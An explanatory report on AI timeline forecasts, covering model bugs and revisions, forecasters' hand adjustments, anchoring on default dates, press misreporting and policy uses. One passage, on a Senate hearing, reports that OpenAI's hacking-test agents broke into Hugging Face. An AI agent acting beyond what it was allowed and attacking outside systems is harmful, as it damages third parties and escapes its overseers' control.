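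titotal also let the computer choose the curve's upper limit, which the forecasters had set by hand, and it concluded that AI had nearly reached its maximum score already. Lifland had the better of that exchange. The computer's limit was about 0.5, and METR's reference solutions already scored 1.0, so it made sense to set the limit by judgment.

Together, the corrections suggested or inspired by two outside readers, titotal and Peter Johnson, moved the simpler model's median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They also cut the chance of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The group describes such changes as normal in a new field and still thinks the model was worth publishing.

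Reading the code was not enough to find these problems. In *The practical value of flawed models*, another blogger described setting the probability of superexponential growth to about zero while trying out the simulation, because the curve looked suspicious. This blogger had still missed how strange the curve was and many of the other problems titotal found, despite having the whole program and not only sliders like the En-ROADS user who overlooked the solar power projections.

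### From January 2027 to December 2031

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. With superexponential growth and each parameter set to Lifland's median, the old model gave January 2027 as the arrival date for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. Lifland and colleagues published an estimate of what caused the five-year difference.

| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
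| AI speeds up research less before it becomes a superhuman coder | About 2 years later |
| Updated parameters, mostly for time horizons | About 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year later |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labour | About 1 year later |

The two-year item has three causes. The bug produced about half of the excess speed-up on the way to a superhuman coder. The other half came from the method of filling in values between today and that point, which was too optimistic even without the bug. The third cause was that the builders assumed, without realising it, that software does not get harder to improve.

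Suppose AI permanently doubles the research effort at a company. In the old model, software efficiency then grows twice as fast forever, so after three years the company is three years ahead of where it would have been without AI. But if researchers have to double their effort each time software efficiency doubles (a β of 1 in the AI Futures Model), the software eventually becomes twice as efficient as it would have been, and growth returns to its old pace. At Kwa's estimate of fivefold growth a year, the company's lead levels off at about five months of progress.

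Very little of the five-year change came from new evidence about AI. Horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than the old medians implied, which added about seven months. The rest came mostly from the builders rethinking their equations and projections. Lifland and Jurkovic's model had included a version of most of the relevant quantities, but it left out experiment compute and had no setting for adding it.

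The choice between superexponential and steady growth still matters as much as all of these corrections together. Kokotajlo's switch to a steady pace in December 2025 also moved the date by five years, to 2034. With the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, Kokotajlo's steady-pace run gave 2030. Kokotajlo was unsure whether the other settings should stay the same, because a steady trend changes what a given horizon means and therefore what the target should be.

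In April 2026 the forecasts moved earlier again, this time mainly because of new evidence. METR had revised its test and measured new models, including Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizons continued the fast trend. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. This change, which was a judgment rather than a measurement, removes about one and a half doublings. Over one quarter, new evidence and revised judgments moved Lifland's median for an Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, reversing about a third of the earlier five-year delay.

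### The takeoff models

The second half of the AI 2027 forecast, from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, received much less scrutiny. The builders derived its central number, the 0.7 by which each doubling of the speed-up shortens, from a single guess about how long human researchers would take to get from one milestone to the next.

In the AI Futures Model, only 17% of runs have doublings that speed up as much as that, although a famous scenario had assumed such a speedup eight months earlier. The main cause of the change was a new estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves, based on how fast AI had moved through the human range on other skills.

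Other assumptions are harder to see. In the model, short timelines tend to come with fast takeoffs, partly because the builders linked the parameters for coding and research taste, so a run with fast progress in one usually has fast progress in the other. Kokotajlo is not sure that short timelines and fast takeoffs go together. If AI takes longer to automate research, companies will have far more computing power by then, which could make the takeoff faster.

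Until August 2026 the model also assumed that companies could benefit from each better algorithm without training a new AI. The AI Futures Project then added the retraining time and warned that there might be "similar things we haven't thought of yet". It also corrected a shortcut in the code that treated today's progress as if people were making it without help from AI. As AI began to speed up research noticeably, the shortcut would have counted some of that help twice and given dates that were too early.

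Independent critics have mostly attacked the idea that software alone can drive a takeoff. The critic titotal was confident that it cannot, but did not argue the point. The best evidence concerns whether AIs doing research can make up for a shortage of chips. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated this from a decade of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Using one measure of computing power, they estimated that labour could replace it fairly easily. Using another, which allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, they estimated that labour could hardly replace it at all. If the first estimate is right, millions of AIs doing research could speed up progress enormously with existing chips, but if the second is right, they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

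The AI Futures Model uses a very wide range for the speed-up from unlimited coding labour, which allows for both cases. The width fairly reflects the evidence, but the median takeoff then depends on where the model's builders centred the range.

The model's results also depend on the 105% ceiling on the automation curve. With Kwa's ceiling of 100%, AI in the model could never do all of the coding. No benchmark can yet show which ceiling is right.

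### Why the ranges missed these errors

The April 2025 model's forecast for a superhuman coder was too early, though its uncertainty was wide enough that it did not look overconfident. Its 80% range ran from October 2025 to 2039, which easily includes December 2031. But its median was August 2027, and the new model gave a 9% chance by then.

Monte Carlo simulation could not have revealed the bug or the assumption that software does not get harder to improve, because every run contained both, just as every run of the bacteria model assumes enough food. IHME's intervals failed for a similar reason, since they left out the chance of a slow decline in deaths.

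The program also cannot vary a number that its builders treat as exact. In 2025 these numbers included the 10% and the starting horizon of 15 minutes, even though METR's estimate of the starting horizon had clear error bars. In May, Lifland added uncertainty about the 10%, which moved the median by only a month. Better modelling of diminishing returns in the same update moved it by 13 months, so the earlier treatment of diminishing returns had affected the forecast more than the fixed 10%.

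A stronger test came in November 2026, when METR's report implied a speed-up from AI that was very unlikely under the August model. That could have been chance, but an error in the model, its settings or the speed-up estimate is much more likely. In 2025 the model overestimated the speed of progress before full automation, and by late 2026 it seemed to underestimate it.

Commenting on titotal's post, Gregory Lewis suggested using a wide set of models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving the AI 2027 model very little weight. The group's later mixture of three methods partly follows this suggestion, but none of the three assumes that progress stops.

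### Widening the ranges by hand

The forecasters know that the simulations leave things out, so they adjust the results before publishing their own views. In December 2025, the simulation with Lifland's settings gave a median of late 2030 for the arrival of an Automated Coder. Lifland moved the median to mid-2032, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model, and moved the date by which an Automated Coder had a 90% chance of arriving from 2062 to 2085.

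Lifland adjusted the takeoff forecast in the opposite direction. The model gave a 43% chance of reaching superintelligence within three years of an Automated Coder, and Lifland raised it to 60%, largely because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy. Unknown mistakes in the model could also mean a slower takeoff than it forecast, but Lifland thought the reasons to expect a faster one were stronger.

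That December, Kokotajlo pushed the model's dates back by a year and widened the range at both ends, leaving a 6% chance of no AGI even by 2050. His intuition was that an Automated Coder could not be more than five years away. He gave that some weight but mostly deferred to the model's later date. His much smaller adjustment in August 2026 came from a comparison with *AI 2027*. Events seemed to be moving at about 75% of the speed it described, which pointed to an Automated Coder in mid-2027. He also became slightly more confident because the three methods agreed.

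Halstead made the most explicit corrections. Besides lowering the model's chance of an Automated Coder arriving by January 2030, Halstead lowered the chance of one arriving by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. For takeoff, Halstead gave each run a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for AI speeding up chip production. A quarter of the runs also got a minimum length of six months, in case research has slow steps that the model leaves out. These numbers are rough guesses, but anyone can see and replace them more easily than an adjustment that a forecaster makes by feel.

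Such feelings strongly affect the published dates. The AI Futures Project listed differences in parameters when it explained why Lifland and Kokotajlo disagreed, but it attributed the biggest difference in their final adjustments to "a pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that recent progress in coding agents pointed to an Automated Coder in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

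There is little evidence yet about whether the adjustments improve the forecasts. Lifland had moved the AI 2027 model's median from December 2028 to 2030 to allow for unknown errors, and was glad to have done so when errors turned up. Lifland made similar adjustments in December 2025 and August 2026, and that August forecast the Automated Coder for January 2030. By November, Lifland and the rest of the group expected that in 2027 AI would be able to replace a company's researchers, which is a harder milestone.

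## Defaults and headline numbers: how readers anchor on what is shown first

The corrections the AI forecasters make by hand help only the readers who look for them. Most people see the date on an opening screen or in a headline, and psychologists have studied since the 1970s how strongly the first number someone sees influences later judgments.

### The wheel and the United Nations

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which they spun a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

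Psychologists often measure the pull by dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 0.36

An index of 0 would mean that the wheel's number had no effect on people's estimates, and an index of 1 would mean that their estimates shifted by as much as the number did.

In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues tested anchoring in a large replication project with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples, using four questions from a study Kahneman had worked on. For one question, they told some people that San Francisco is more than 1,500 miles from New York and others that it is less than 6,000 miles away, then asked everyone for the distance. Across the four questions, the two groups' answers differed by about 1.2 to 2.4 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. But both statements about the distance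 are true, so a sensible person would use them as hints, and part of the effect is therefore reasonable inference rather than a mistake.

Irrelevant numbers seem to have much less influence when nobody asks people to consider them. In 2020, David Shanks and colleagues tried to reproduce a finding that a nearby number, such as one in a restaurant's name, changes how much people expect to pay. They found little or no effect.

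A date from an AI forecasting website is much closer to the San Francisco question than to the restaurant's name, because it is an answer to the reader's question from people who have thought about the subject for years. It makes sense for readers to move towards it, but it can mislead them if they misunderstand what it means.

### Leaving the sliders alone

Experiments on defaults usually compare people who get an option unless they refuse it with people who get it only if they ask. In 2003 Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans online whether they would be organ donors. When donation was the default, 82% agreed, compared with 42% when people had to opt in. When people had to choose without a default, 79% agreed.

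Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 experiments on defaults, with more than 73,000 participants, in a 2019 meta-analysis. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations, so a typical person in the default group favored the default option more than about three-quarters of the comparison group did. Results varied a lot, and some experiments found no effect. Defaults had larger effects when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

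The true average effect of defaults is probably smaller. In 2022 Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed a broader collection of "nudge" experiments, including some on defaults, and found no evidence of an average effect after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. Defaults had larger effects than most other nudges in the original data, so this finding suggests that their effect is smaller than reported, but not necessarily zero.

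Keeping a simulator's default settings also differs from keeping the default on an organ donor form, because the user has only looked at a graph, not made a decision with consequences. Still, visitors can easily take the opening settings as a recommendation, and many may never change them. Zhao and colleagues (2023) found that many people using web simulations to learn statistics studied the display attentively but did not move the controls without guidance. The Hagen experiment can't show how often En-ROADS users leave the controls alone, because the researchers gave them a target to reach.

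Visitors miss more when the result is more sensitive to the inputs. Another Epoch AI simulator used trends in spending and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* reports the simulator's results with forecasts from a tournament in place of its default inputs. The forecasters included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records.

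| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Median arrival of transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |

The same equations gave medians 29 years apart, depending on the inputs. The default was arguably the best of the three sets, since the superforecasters had expected spending of $35 million in 2024, but Epoch AI estimated that spending had reached $60 million in 2023. But a visitor who looked only at the opening screen would have seen 2036 without learning how much the date depended on spending growth.

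The AI Futures Model is similarly sensitive. Thomas Kwa of METR noted that a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. He thought the model should not be so sensitive to it. The website has five main sliders and puts the other controls deeper in the site. This is sensible for a model with 33 parameters, but it means that readers don't initially see most of the choices behind the date they are shown first.

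### Estate agents, judges and forecasters

Anchors influence experts too. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale took estate agents to a real house, gave them a booklet of information with either a high or a low asking price, and asked what the house was worth. Kahneman later reported that the difference between the agents' average valuations in the high-price and low-price groups was 41% of the difference between the asking prices, against 48% for business students with no experience of property. The agents insisted that the asking price had not influenced them. In 2006 Birte Englich and colleagues had German legal professionals roll loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter in an imaginary case. Those who rolled a 3 gave about five months on average, and those who rolled a 9 gave about eight. The study was small, and real sentences go through more checks.

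Professional forecasters show a related pattern outside the laboratory. Federal Reserve economists Sean Campbell and Steven Sharpe found in 2009 that their forecasts of monthly economic statistics stayed too close to the previous months' figures. Bond traders seemed to correct for this bias, since interest rates reacted only to the part of each surprise that the bias could not explain.

Prior knowledge sometimes protects readers from anchoring. Andrew Smith and colleagues reported in 2013 that people who knew more about a subject moved less towards an anchor, presumably because they had a rough answer of their own to start from. Readers of AI timelines have much less of this protection, because nobody has yet seen a company automate its research.

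There is less evidence about policymakers. Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's development department in 2019 and found that their choices changed when the same outcomes were described as losses instead of gains. This suggests that such officials have ordinary biases, but the study did not test anchoring. Officials also usually see several numbers, have advisers and take weeks to decide, while laboratory participants see one number and answer within a minute. The laboratory figures are therefore better evidence that anchors can influence experts than of how much a default date influences a government.

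In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that, while choosing parameters for their AI forecasts, they had tried not to look at the resulting dates, in case they unconsciously picked values that confirmed their views. Lifland had broken this rule once by looking at the results of the simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters. That doesn't prove the choice was biased, but outsiders could not have discovered it by reading the code.

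### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

A set of numbers can become a default without a website if enough people start with it. Around 2011 climate researchers agreed on four standard pathways for greenhouse gases, so that they could run different climate models on the same futures. Each pathway is named for the extra heat the planet would trap in 2100, in watts per square metre, so RCP8.5 is the hottest. A team in Austria led by Keywan Riahi built it by assuming 12 billion people, slow technical progress, heavy use of coal and no climate policy. About nine in ten of the no-policy scenarios published by then had lower emissions.

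RCP8.5 was the clearest example of a world without climate policy, so researchers comparing action with inaction used it to represent inaction. It also suited climate modelers, because a large temperature change is easier to distinguish from natural variation. Many of them called it "business as usual". That phrase can mean "no new policies", which was true of RCP8.5, or "what will probably happen", which was not, so it could make a conditional projection look like a forecast.

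In a 2017 paper in *Science*, Solomon Hsiang and colleagues projected that the poorest third of American counties would probably lose between 2% and 20% of their income late in the century under RCP8.5, which the paper's summary equated with "business-as-usual emissions". The US government's *National Climate Assessment* drew on the same research the next year, and many news reports repeated that warming could cost the country 10% of its economy. The 10% loss corresponds to about 8°C of global warming, which is extreme even for RCP8.5.

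In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that researchers should stop presenting RCP8.5 as the likely result of taking no further climate action. The scenario requires a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which is more than some estimates of recoverable coal, while the policies of the time were projected to lead to about 3°C of warming. Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie counted thousands of papers that used RCP8.5, many of which called it business as usual. A baseline that is too hot exaggerates both the harm of current policies and the benefit of changing them.

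Some of that research is still useful. A study of maize at 3°C of warming still applies if the world reaches 3°C decades later than in RCP8.5, provided that readers look up the result by temperature and not by date. This approach works less well for sea level, which depends on how long the world has been warm.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in 2020, calculating that total carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 had come within 1% of it, closer than to any other pathway, and that it would remain the best match until mid-century under current and stated policies. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match relied on emissions from changes in land use, and that fossil fuel emissions were falling well below the pathway. Their argument is better, because the four pathways differ little in their early years, just as World3's scenarios all fitted the data before the peak,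 so a match up to 2020 is weak evidence about 2100.

A stronger defence of RCP8.5 is that planners need a bad case. Thawing permafrost or weaker absorption by forests could put more carbon in the air than human emissions alone would suggest, and an engineer designing a sea wall has good reason to consider that possibility. This justifies running the scenario, but not calling it business as usual.

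Newer scenario sets have moved away from RCP8.5 in steps. The IPCC's 2021 report used an updated version, SSP5-8.5, along with a lower no-policy pathway, and judged the likelihood of such high emissions to be low, given recent changes in the energy sector. The plan for the next round of climate models, led by Detlef van Vuuren of the Dutch environment agency, treats the old high end as implausible and sets a lower one. By then the label was also being used in political attacks. An executive order that Trump signed in May 2025 cited federal agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading science.

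### A bridge that opens in 2029, 2030 or 2033

A forecast date can be any of several statistics, and in a skewed forecast these can differ by years. Suppose a town plans a bridge at the start of 2026. It must first get a permit and then build the bridge. Each stage has a 35% chance of taking one year, a 35% chance of taking two years, and a 30% chance of taking six years, and a delay in one stage does not affect the other.

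| Total time | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 7 years | 8 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 12.25% | 24.5% | 12.25% | 21% | 21% | 9% |

The mode, or most likely outcome, is three years, so the bridge opens in 2029. The median is the time by which the chance that the bridge is ready reaches 50%. That chance is 49% within four years and 70% within seven, so the median is 2033. Running the model once with each stage set to its median of two years, which AI forecasters call a median-parameter run, gives 2030.

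All three dates come from the same beliefs. If the mayor gives the mode in one interview and the median in the next, a reporter could write that the bridge is four years late, even though no one has applied for the permit yet.

### January 2026

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' mode for AGI, the single most likely year, rather than their median when they published it in April 2025. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The announcement on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, *Introducing AI 2027*, had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario explaining that 2027 had been the mode.

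The AI Futures Model came out at the end of December on a website that opened with Lifland's median parameters, labeled as his at the top left of the page. In the first week of January, the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his timeline, and other outlets followed.

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which has the same wording as the Guardian's report, reports that Kokotajlo and his co-authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027", and had set a new horizon of 2034 for superintelligence. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) and TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) had repeated the 2034 date by 7 January.

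The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all made the same two mistakes. They took the dates shown first on the website as Kokotajlo's view and compared the old mode with the new model's median-parameter run. The Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians, which he had posted on X. The Guardian, the Mirror and the magazine Inc. implied that the group had been confident about 2027.

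The group's own records show how much the comparison exaggerated the change. When someone gave only a year, the group assumes the middle of that year.

| | April 2025 | January 2026 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years later |
| The dates in the news | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

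The newspapers were right about the direction, and Kokotajlo had said publicly that progress was slower than in the scenario. The Guardian was also fairly careful. It called 2027 a "most likely" guess, said that some of the team had longer timelines, and quoted Kokotajlo's remark that their timelines were already longer than 2027 at publication. But it ended the quotation just before his actual estimate, "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", so a reader who wanted to know when he expected AGI would have come away with 2034.

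The builders share the blame. They admitted that they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently, so a journalist who wanted to compare median with median, or mode with mode, would have had to dig for the numbers. The year in the scenario's title, which is what most people remember, was itself a mode. As with the heading on IHME's dashboard, which Schroeder thought readers should have heeded, the explanation was on the page, but the large date beside it was easier to notice.

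The group wrote to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that anything in its article was wrong. The group then changed the website to open with Kokotajlo's parameters, sensibly assuming that most visitors come because of him. This prevents the same mistake, but the date shown first still comes from one person's settings and leaves out his own adjustments. Since August 2026 the site has also opened with only the uplift method, and visitors reach the revenue and time-horizon methods through a menu, although the group's published forecasts combine all three.

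The wrong date lasted much longer than the setting that produced it. On 12 October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his "median AGI timeline" from 2027 to 2034 in January. That claim presents an old mode as a median, the result of Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's opinion, and a date for superintelligence as a date for AGI. It was also out of date, because by August Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on an AI that could replace a company's human researchers arriving before 2029.

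### Questions and conditions

The wording of a survey question can anchor experts' forecasts, much as a model's defaults anchor its users. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outdo people. They asked some for the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of arriving, and others for the chance that it would arrive within a given number of years. Both versions measure the same forecast, so consistent answers would have matched. But the researchers who were given the years put the milestones later, possibly because those years suggested a normal range for the answer.

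The definition of the milestone mattered even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. For the full automation of every occupation, it gave 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The second date should therefore be no later than the first, but it is 69 years later. A headline that quotes either year as what AI researchers expect reflects the choice of question as much as the researchers' views. *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) uses these results to argue that most experts have not thought deeply about forecasting AGI. That seems fair, although the conclusion also suits people who publish a rival forecast.

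Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts did not make clear whether they gave the date a milestone would actually arrive or the date it would arrive if nobody slowed AI down. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their supplementary documents had implied the first, while some of the team had explicitly assumed the second. They chose to give dates that assume progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, because they thought this more informative than guessing the chances of various slowdowns.

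The two kinds of date can be far apart. Suppose a forecast gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030 if nobody slows AI down, and there is a 20% chance that governments or companies slow it enough to push the milestone past that date. The chance that the milestone arrives by then is 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, so the median date that allows for a slowdown is later than January 2030. In demographers' terms, the group used to publish something between a forecast and a conditional projection, and now publishes a conditional projection.

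The condition is as easy to overlook as IHME's was. The group's November update is titled *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, but the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" appears only in the text. There, Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. The post also urges companies and governments to pause or slow AI development. If they do, the date in the title will probably be wrong.

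## What AI forecasts have done to policy beliefs so far

AI forecasting models have most clearly changed the beliefs of the people who built them. The AI Futures Project has published a record of when Kokotajlo and Lifland expected AGI over the years. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 in mid-2024, before any timelines model had given results. It fell partly because AI did better than Lifland expected on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Lifland attributes part of the last drop to spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines.

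The models then helped to move Lifland's date to 2031 and later back to 2035. So in November 2025, after a year of modelling, Lifland gave the same year as in mid-2024, but now with reasons that other people could check. Benchmark scores and other people's opinions had earlier moved the date by 25 years, much more than the four or so years that the models moved it in each direction.

Kokotajlo's median forecast dropped to 2027 when he joined OpenAI in late 2022, more than two years before he published the scenario AI 2027. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of the argument that Lifland and Jurkovic were building from METR's machine-learning tasks. Theirs was the first timelines model that he credits with changing his mind. He said he probably found the argument convincing because other events had already shaped his intuitions, such as slowing gains from pretraining, the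 first and largest stage of training an AI. In December 2025 he again relied mostly on a model, which gave a later date than his intuition suggested.

Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts were eight years apart in mid-2024 and three years apart in April 2025, as Lifland's date moved earlier and Kokotajlo's moved later. The models may have helped narrow the gap, but the two had also spent most of that time writing a scenario together, which could have narrowed it on its own.

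### The vice president and the story

In May 2025, about seven weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Kokotajlo, a recent guest on Douthat's podcast. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

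This shows that the scenario reached one of the most powerful people in the American government, which few forecasts do, but it is weak evidence that it changed his mind. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. The scenario has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that they were trying to predict accurately, not to recommend anything. A reader who already sees AI mainly as a race with China can find plenty in it to support that view.

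Any effect AI 2027 had on Vance came from its story, not from a simulator. The interactive AI Futures Model did not exist until seven months later, and although the scenario's two supporting models were already online, Vance mentioned only the paper. In January 2026, by contrast, the newspapers used a date from the simulator to judge the story.

### A guess given to the Senate

Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 and published his five-minute talk as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He said that companies might automate AI research any year now, and that his own guess was "about 50% chance by end of 2028". He did not mention *AI 2027* or the simulator.

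The number matches a forecast he published in August, which gave a 50% chance that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. He based that forecast on the model's output, which he adjusted slightly by hand. So a result from the simulator probably reached the Senate, but without the simulator's name or its condition that nobody slows AI down. Calling it a personal guess was honest, and probably gave the senators a better idea of its uncertainty than a chart would have. The number was out of date six weeks later, when Kokotajlo and his colleagues all thought that such an AI would probably arrive in 2027.

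The Senate hearing reported in Liu (2026), *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, was mostly about something that had already happened. The central example was a break-in in July by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills, and that about 700 of them took part in the break-in. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, also forecast that companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years.

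Liu reports exchanges about who should pay for the damage, how many incidents stay secret, and China. Senator Joni Ernst said that "if we pause, we're not going to see China pause", much as Vance had said a year earlier. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents run uncontrolled. Neither argument depended on a forecast date. The break-in seems to have drawn the senators' attention more than any forecast did, though Kokotajlo combined the two, warning that a similar incident in a year or two might go unnoticed.

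One of Kokotajlo's two requests is also connected to the model in a way the senators could not have seen. He said that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half of their computing power on AI research and development, and that cutting this to 10% would slow them significantly. In the December version of the AI Futures Model, a tenfold increase in experiment compute counts as only about a 4.5-fold increase. By the same rule, a fifth of the compute counts as about 35% as much, so the cut could reduce the pace of experiments by as much as 65%. Kokotajlo gave no such figure, which would have depended on the builders' choice of that rule.

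### From a date to a plan

On 9 July 2026 the group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The 2040 is a target, like the 1.5°C in the Paris Agreement, while the 2027 in the earlier title was the year the group thought most likely. Anyone who sees both titles could easily conclude that the group has moved its forecast by 13 years.

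The group's reasons for such a long delay have little to do with when AI will arrive. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2035 could accept this whole argument.

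The forecasts had more effect on the group's sense of urgency. In Plan A, countries cooperate before the United States seriously regulates its own companies. In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested that it may be good to start with American rules. The paper responded to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had asked for ways to deliberately slow automated AI development, and the group had spent less than a week on its proposals. In November, after the forecast dates had moved much earlier, Lifland and colleagues called it "incredibly urgent" to pause or slow development, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

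Nikola Jurkovic, who had worked on the 2025 timelines model, went further in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026) and suggested that the median date for superintelligence might now be early 2028. Jurkovic concluded that most non-technical people working on AI safety were doing things that would produce results too late, and that they should instead press AI companies to slow down, or lobby California for a law or executive order within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic recommended lobbying the federal government only if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face one occurred.

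This is the clearest case of a new date changing what someone thinks people should do. The new date came mainly from METR's report on Anthropic. Jurkovic used *AI 2027* for comparison, citing a calculation that the scenario does not reach the speed-up METR found until about March 2027. Lifland and colleagues similarly estimated that the real speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario.

That comparison can mislead people who remember only the story. In February 2026, the group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which would put takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. The February figure combined many measures, while the November one covered only how much AI was speeding up AI progress. Being five months ahead on that measure does not mean everything else in the scenario will happen five months early.

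### Six weeks that count as three days

At the end of November the group used its model to judge Anthropic's recent decision to delay pretraining its next AI until at least January (Lotz, 2026). Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026). A day later Lifland reported that in the group's modelling the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

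The estimated loss is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the run waits. Researchers keep improving the software, and the company can keep adding chips. At Kwa's estimate of 13-fold growth a year, a run that starts six weeks later can use about a third more effective compute, which makes up for much of the wait. The company still loses the help that the new AI would have given its researchers in the meantime. Losing two or three days out of 42 is roughly like doing research 5% to 7% more slowly for six weeks. If the new AI would have made research 20% faster, the loss would be about eight days.

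The pretraining delay also happens only once. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies to every new AI, so the group estimates a much larger effect. Lifland estimates that if the company kept up this wait throughout takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. That is at least four times the effect of the pretraining delay, though the wait is only a third as long.

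If the law required the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends, the two delays would be about two months and three and a half to five months. Lifland calls the assumptions behind these figures generous because they have the rule start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. The rule would probably achieve less if companies applied it only to major new models. Gould and Bostock got similar results for superintelligence, but they used the same model, so their agreement adds little evidence.

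Amodei and Lifland could both be right about the six weeks. Amodei was describing Anthropic's place in a race, where a rival can use the time to catch up, while Lifland was estimating when dangerous AI arrives. The model also leaves out some possible effects of a delay. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from improving its AI to safety work, which would slow its research directly. Lifland wants a pause partly to show China that the United States is serious, and no estimate of days saved includes that effect.

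The exact figure may also be too low. If AI already helps researchers more than the model assumes, as METR's report implied, then going six weeks without a better AI delays progress by more than the model shows. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the delay, but only slightly.

The modelling cannot have influenced Anthropic's decision, because Lifland published it afterwards. It ranks measures, and the group uses the ranking to argue for waiting periods longer than 90 days. But the group's main disagreement with Amodei is about how much extra time is needed to reduce the risk. Amodei has written that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce it, while Lifland thinks that would take many years. They could therefore want different laws even if they agreed on every forecast date.

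### Whether a date changes anyone's mind

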